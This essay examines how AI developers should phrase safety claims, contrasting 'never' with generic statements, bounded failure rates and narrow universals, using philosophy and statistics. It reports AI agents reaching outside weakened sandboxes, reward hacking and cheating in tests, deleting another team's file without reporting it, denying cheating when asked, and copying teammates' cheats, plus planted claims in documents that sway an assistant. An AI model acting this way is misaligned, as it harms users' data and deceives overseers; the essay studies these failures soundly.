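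A model can be rated low-risk even if it sometimes reaches outside its sandbox in tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. In tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

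The claim that Mythos 5.2 never reaches outside its sandbox is therefore false, but the rating could still be right, because it concerns much worse outcomes. That depends on how often reaching outside leads to serious harm. At the 3.1% rate, the model would reach outside about 31,000 times in a million tasks under the test's conditions. If each time had a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm would be 3%. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance, it would be about 95%. Real sandboxes should be stronger than the one in the test, which lowers both figures by an unknown amount.

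Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the risk from misalignment is low, but calls such assessments "a function of vibes" and wants to know what results would have changed them. For example, graders estimated that biology teams using Mythos 5.2 would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, while the estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next threshold for biological risk, but outsiders can't tell whether 15 days was close because they don't know what figure would have reached it.

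### Cheating rates measured by outsiders

Independent testers have begun to publish rates for a more common fault, *reward hacking*, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) adds that the scenarios covered 11 environments and the testers ran each variant five times. The figures for Claude and Grok below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

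| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of no cheating in ten runs on randomly chosen scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 13% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.08% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.005% |

The best and worst models differ enormously, and a customer choosing between them would learn far more from these figures than from the word "safe". But someone who tried each model on ten tasks could easily miss the differences among the models in the first four rows.

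In one scenario close to the file assistant's work, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

An average over scenarios doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent with a 0.8% average might cheat in 0.8% of runs on every scenario, or in 20% of runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The second agent would be much safer for a customer who never meets that scenario and much worse for one who meets it daily.

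Other tests also found few models that never cheated. AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions, and found that all but one cheated when the instructions didn't forbid it. The exception had only 23 chances to cheat under those instructions, so its true cheating rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

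### What regulators and auditors ask for

AI models do not yet have a counterpart to the aviation and nuclear rules that produced figures such as one failure per billion hours. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, allow a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developers choose the tiers themselves and may estimate risks in words, such as "low", instead of numbers.

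In the United States, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Such standards could let an auditor check whether a company had run the tests it promised and recorded the results honestly, but the auditor would still need a separate limit on how many unauthorised deletions are acceptable.

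Most existing numerical thresholds don't measure reliability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Anthropic tracks whether AI has doubled the pace of AI development. Both thresholds help decide which models need more scrutiny, but neither limits how often a model may fail.

There is a reasonable case for this caution, because nobody could verify a limit of one catastrophe per billion tasks by testing, and a developer could meet a looser limit by choosing easy tests. The case is much weaker for common faults, which Gray Swan can already measure from outside. A regulator could require developers to publish the rate of unauthorised deletions, the number of tests, the domain and the confidence level without first deciding what rate is acceptable.

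### Tigers with three legs

If "never" is too strong for the evidence, the obvious remedy is to claim less. Weinberg similarly recommends that philosophers accept *exception-tolerant* theories, which a single case can't overturn. These include *generics*, which are general statements without a word such as "all" or "most". For example, "Tigers have four legs" is true even if one tiger has lost a leg.

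Generics are still useful for prediction. Weinberg points out that if tigers attacked us now, we should expect them to have four legs and shouldn't count on outrunning them. Several generics about the same thing can also be true together, such as "tigers have four legs" and "tigers have stripes". Weinberg suggests that philosophers might keep "knowledge is justified true belief" as a generic, alongside its rivals, and count them all as discoveries instead of arguing over which one is the true theory. Weinberg concedes that this might be an unacceptable loss of ambition, but suggests it might instead correct an exaggerated idea of what philosophy should deliver.

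Generics tolerate exceptions, which makes them attractive in philosophy but poor safety claims. Lerner and Leslie (2013), in *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium*, note that "snakes are venomous" is true although only 15% of snake species are, and "cardinals are bright red" is true although only the adult males are. So a generic can be true even when most cases don't fit it. "The assistant respects your files" could sound right to a customer whose files have been safe for a year, while "AI agents delete people's files" could sound right to someone who has been reading the news.

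Generic claims, such as "tigers have four legs", are also hard to test. Weinberg is unsure whether they depend on what is statistically normal, on a thing's proper function, or on something else, but expects strange cases to count for little. Searching for such cases would be like visiting a zoo's ward for amputees to find out how many legs tigers have. But a file assistant's worst failures come from strange cases, such as a folder named "~", so a tester who ignored them would discard the most important evidence.

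Generics also don't combine well. Weinberg observes that nobody could get far in arithmetic from "most numbers have a successor, typically". An assistant whose every step is "normally" safe has the same problem as the chemist. If each step is safe 95% of the time, ten independent steps are all safe only about 60% of the time.

### From "tigers have four legs" to "all tigers have four legs"

Even if a company chose a generic honestly, customers might remember it as a universal claim. Lerner and Leslie review evidence that people often accept a false universal statement when a similar generic is true, a tendency psychologists call the *generic overgeneralisation effect*.

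Leslie and Gelman showed four-year-olds and adults pictures of eight invented animals called "gorps", six with curly hair and two without. The children first pointed to each gorp, which showed they knew all eight were gorps. They then agreed that "all gorps" had curly hair in 51% of trials, even though the two exceptions were in front of them. They agreed in only 21% when asked about "all of *these* gorps". In earlier studies, three-year-olds who made the same mistake about books could correctly say whether all the crayons were in a box, so they understood the word "all".

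The adults in the gorp experiment didn't make the mistake. But Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg found in 2011 that adults often accept statements such as "all ducks lay eggs", which is false because male ducks don't. One explanation is that people think in generics by default, and that judging a real universal takes extra effort, which they don't always make. These experiments used familiar or invented kinds, not product claims. If the effect carries over, "our assistant respects your files" would leave some customers as confident as "our assistant never deletes your files" would, even though the company would have made no checkable promise.

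### Three weaker claims about the same assistant

Lerner and Leslie distinguish generics from statements that give a proportion and from universal statements that spell out their exceptions, such as "lying is always wrong, except when it would save an innocent person's life". The company can choose among the same three kinds of statement when it makes a safety claim about its model.

| Claim | What a customer can infer | What would refute it |
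|---|---|---|
| Generic: "The assistant respects your files" | The next ordinary task will probably go well, with no figure attached | No particular number of deletions |
| Bounded rate: "It deletes files without permission in fewer than one in a million tasks" | A chance of deletion below 0.1% over 1,000 tasks like those it covers | More deletions than chance would explain |
| Narrow universal: "It never does so in sessions under an hour with approval prompts on" | No deletions in such sessions, and nothing about others | One real deletion in such a session |

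Public reports of failures affect these claims differently. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, 622 of them involving destructive actions. The reports are unverified, and a language model sorted them into categories. One confirmed report about the company's assistant could refute the narrow universal claim. The whole collection could not refute a bounded rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, or the generic claim, because its defenders could call every report an exception.

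A claim that a failure rate is below some limit can be refuted if someone counts the tasks. If the true rate were one deletion per million tasks, 10 million tasks would produce ten deletions on average, and the chance of 16 or more would be below 5%. Sixteen deletions would therefore be good evidence against the claim. So would one deletion in the first 1,000 tasks, because the chance of that is below 0.1%.

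A bounded rate would be barely enough over 1,000 tasks for the photographer who has the only copies of the wedding pictures and needs 99.9%, provided the bound itself was almost certain. A hospital planning to run 10 million tasks would need either a much lower bound or a claim about its own narrow set of tasks.

A narrow universal claim has the advantage that a mechanism can support it, as the gatekeeper does for the computers it protects. But the company has to draw the boundary in the right place, and nobody may have thought to mention the relevant condition. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of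 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A claim based on agents working alone could understate the rate of cheating by a factor of 20 or more for agents that can see each other's work.

Statistics offers some help in deciding whether a boundary is worth drawing. Weinberg recommends tools such as the *Akaike information criterion*, which gives each model of the data a score of

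2*k* − 2 ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and *L* is the probability of the results under the model's best-fitting version. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter is justified only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score.

Suppose a later version of the assistant makes five unauthorised deletions in 10,000 tests, all in the 1,000 long sessions. Using separate failure rates for long and short sessions, instead of one rate for both, lowers the score by about 21, which strongly supports the distinction. If the assistant had made only one unauthorised deletion, of a file with a name starting with A to M, using separate rates for the two halves of the alphabet would raise the score by 0.6, so the company would have no good reason to limit its claim to files from N to Z.

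The criterion doesn't prevent overfitting if the company adds an exception to its claim after seeing a failure, such as one for folders named "~". The company should test new folders of that kind before deciding that they are the problem.

### "Never" as a rule for the model

A company may have good reason to tell its assistant never to delete files without permission, even if it can't predict that the assistant will obey. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between an instruction and a prediction in *Intention* (1957) with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the detective has written "butter", the detective's list is wrong. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he bought. Similarly, if the assistant deletes a file without permission, the prediction that it never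 would is wrong, but the rule against doing so may still be right.

A rate wouldn't work as a rule for a single task. An assistant told to delete files without permission at most once in a million tasks can't know whether the present task is the one. It could judge whether an exception such as "unless the files are clearly unimportant" applied, but an attacker could influence that judgment by hiding claims in a document that the files are worthless or that backups exist. Under a rule without exceptions, the assistant has to ask permission regardless of such claims.

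Treating every deletion as a fault also means that engineers investigate each one. If the target were one deletion per million tasks, ten deletions in 10 million tasks would meet it, and nobody would have to investigate. If the company investigated all ten anyway and found that eight came from the same mistake about temporary folders, one repair could remove most of the risk.

Stating a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Kouremetis added an instruction to solve the hacking tasks legitimately, then a stricter version that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But under the strictest instructions, eight of the 22 models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when told not to. Some of the cheating also changed form, as models searched less for published answers and probed the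 test system more. The file assistant's makers would therefore have to check whether a rule against deleting files had led the assistant to overwrite more of them.

A rule that says "never" also doesn't help the company decide when to stop testing and release the product. If zero unauthorized deletions were the only acceptable result, every further precaution would be justified and the assistant would never be released. To decide, the company needs to estimate how often the assistant will break the rule and how much harm that will do. It can publish the rule and the estimate separately, by saying that it has instructed the assistant never to delete files without permission, that it saw no such deletions in 10,000 tests, and that those tests can't rule out a rate of one in 4,000.
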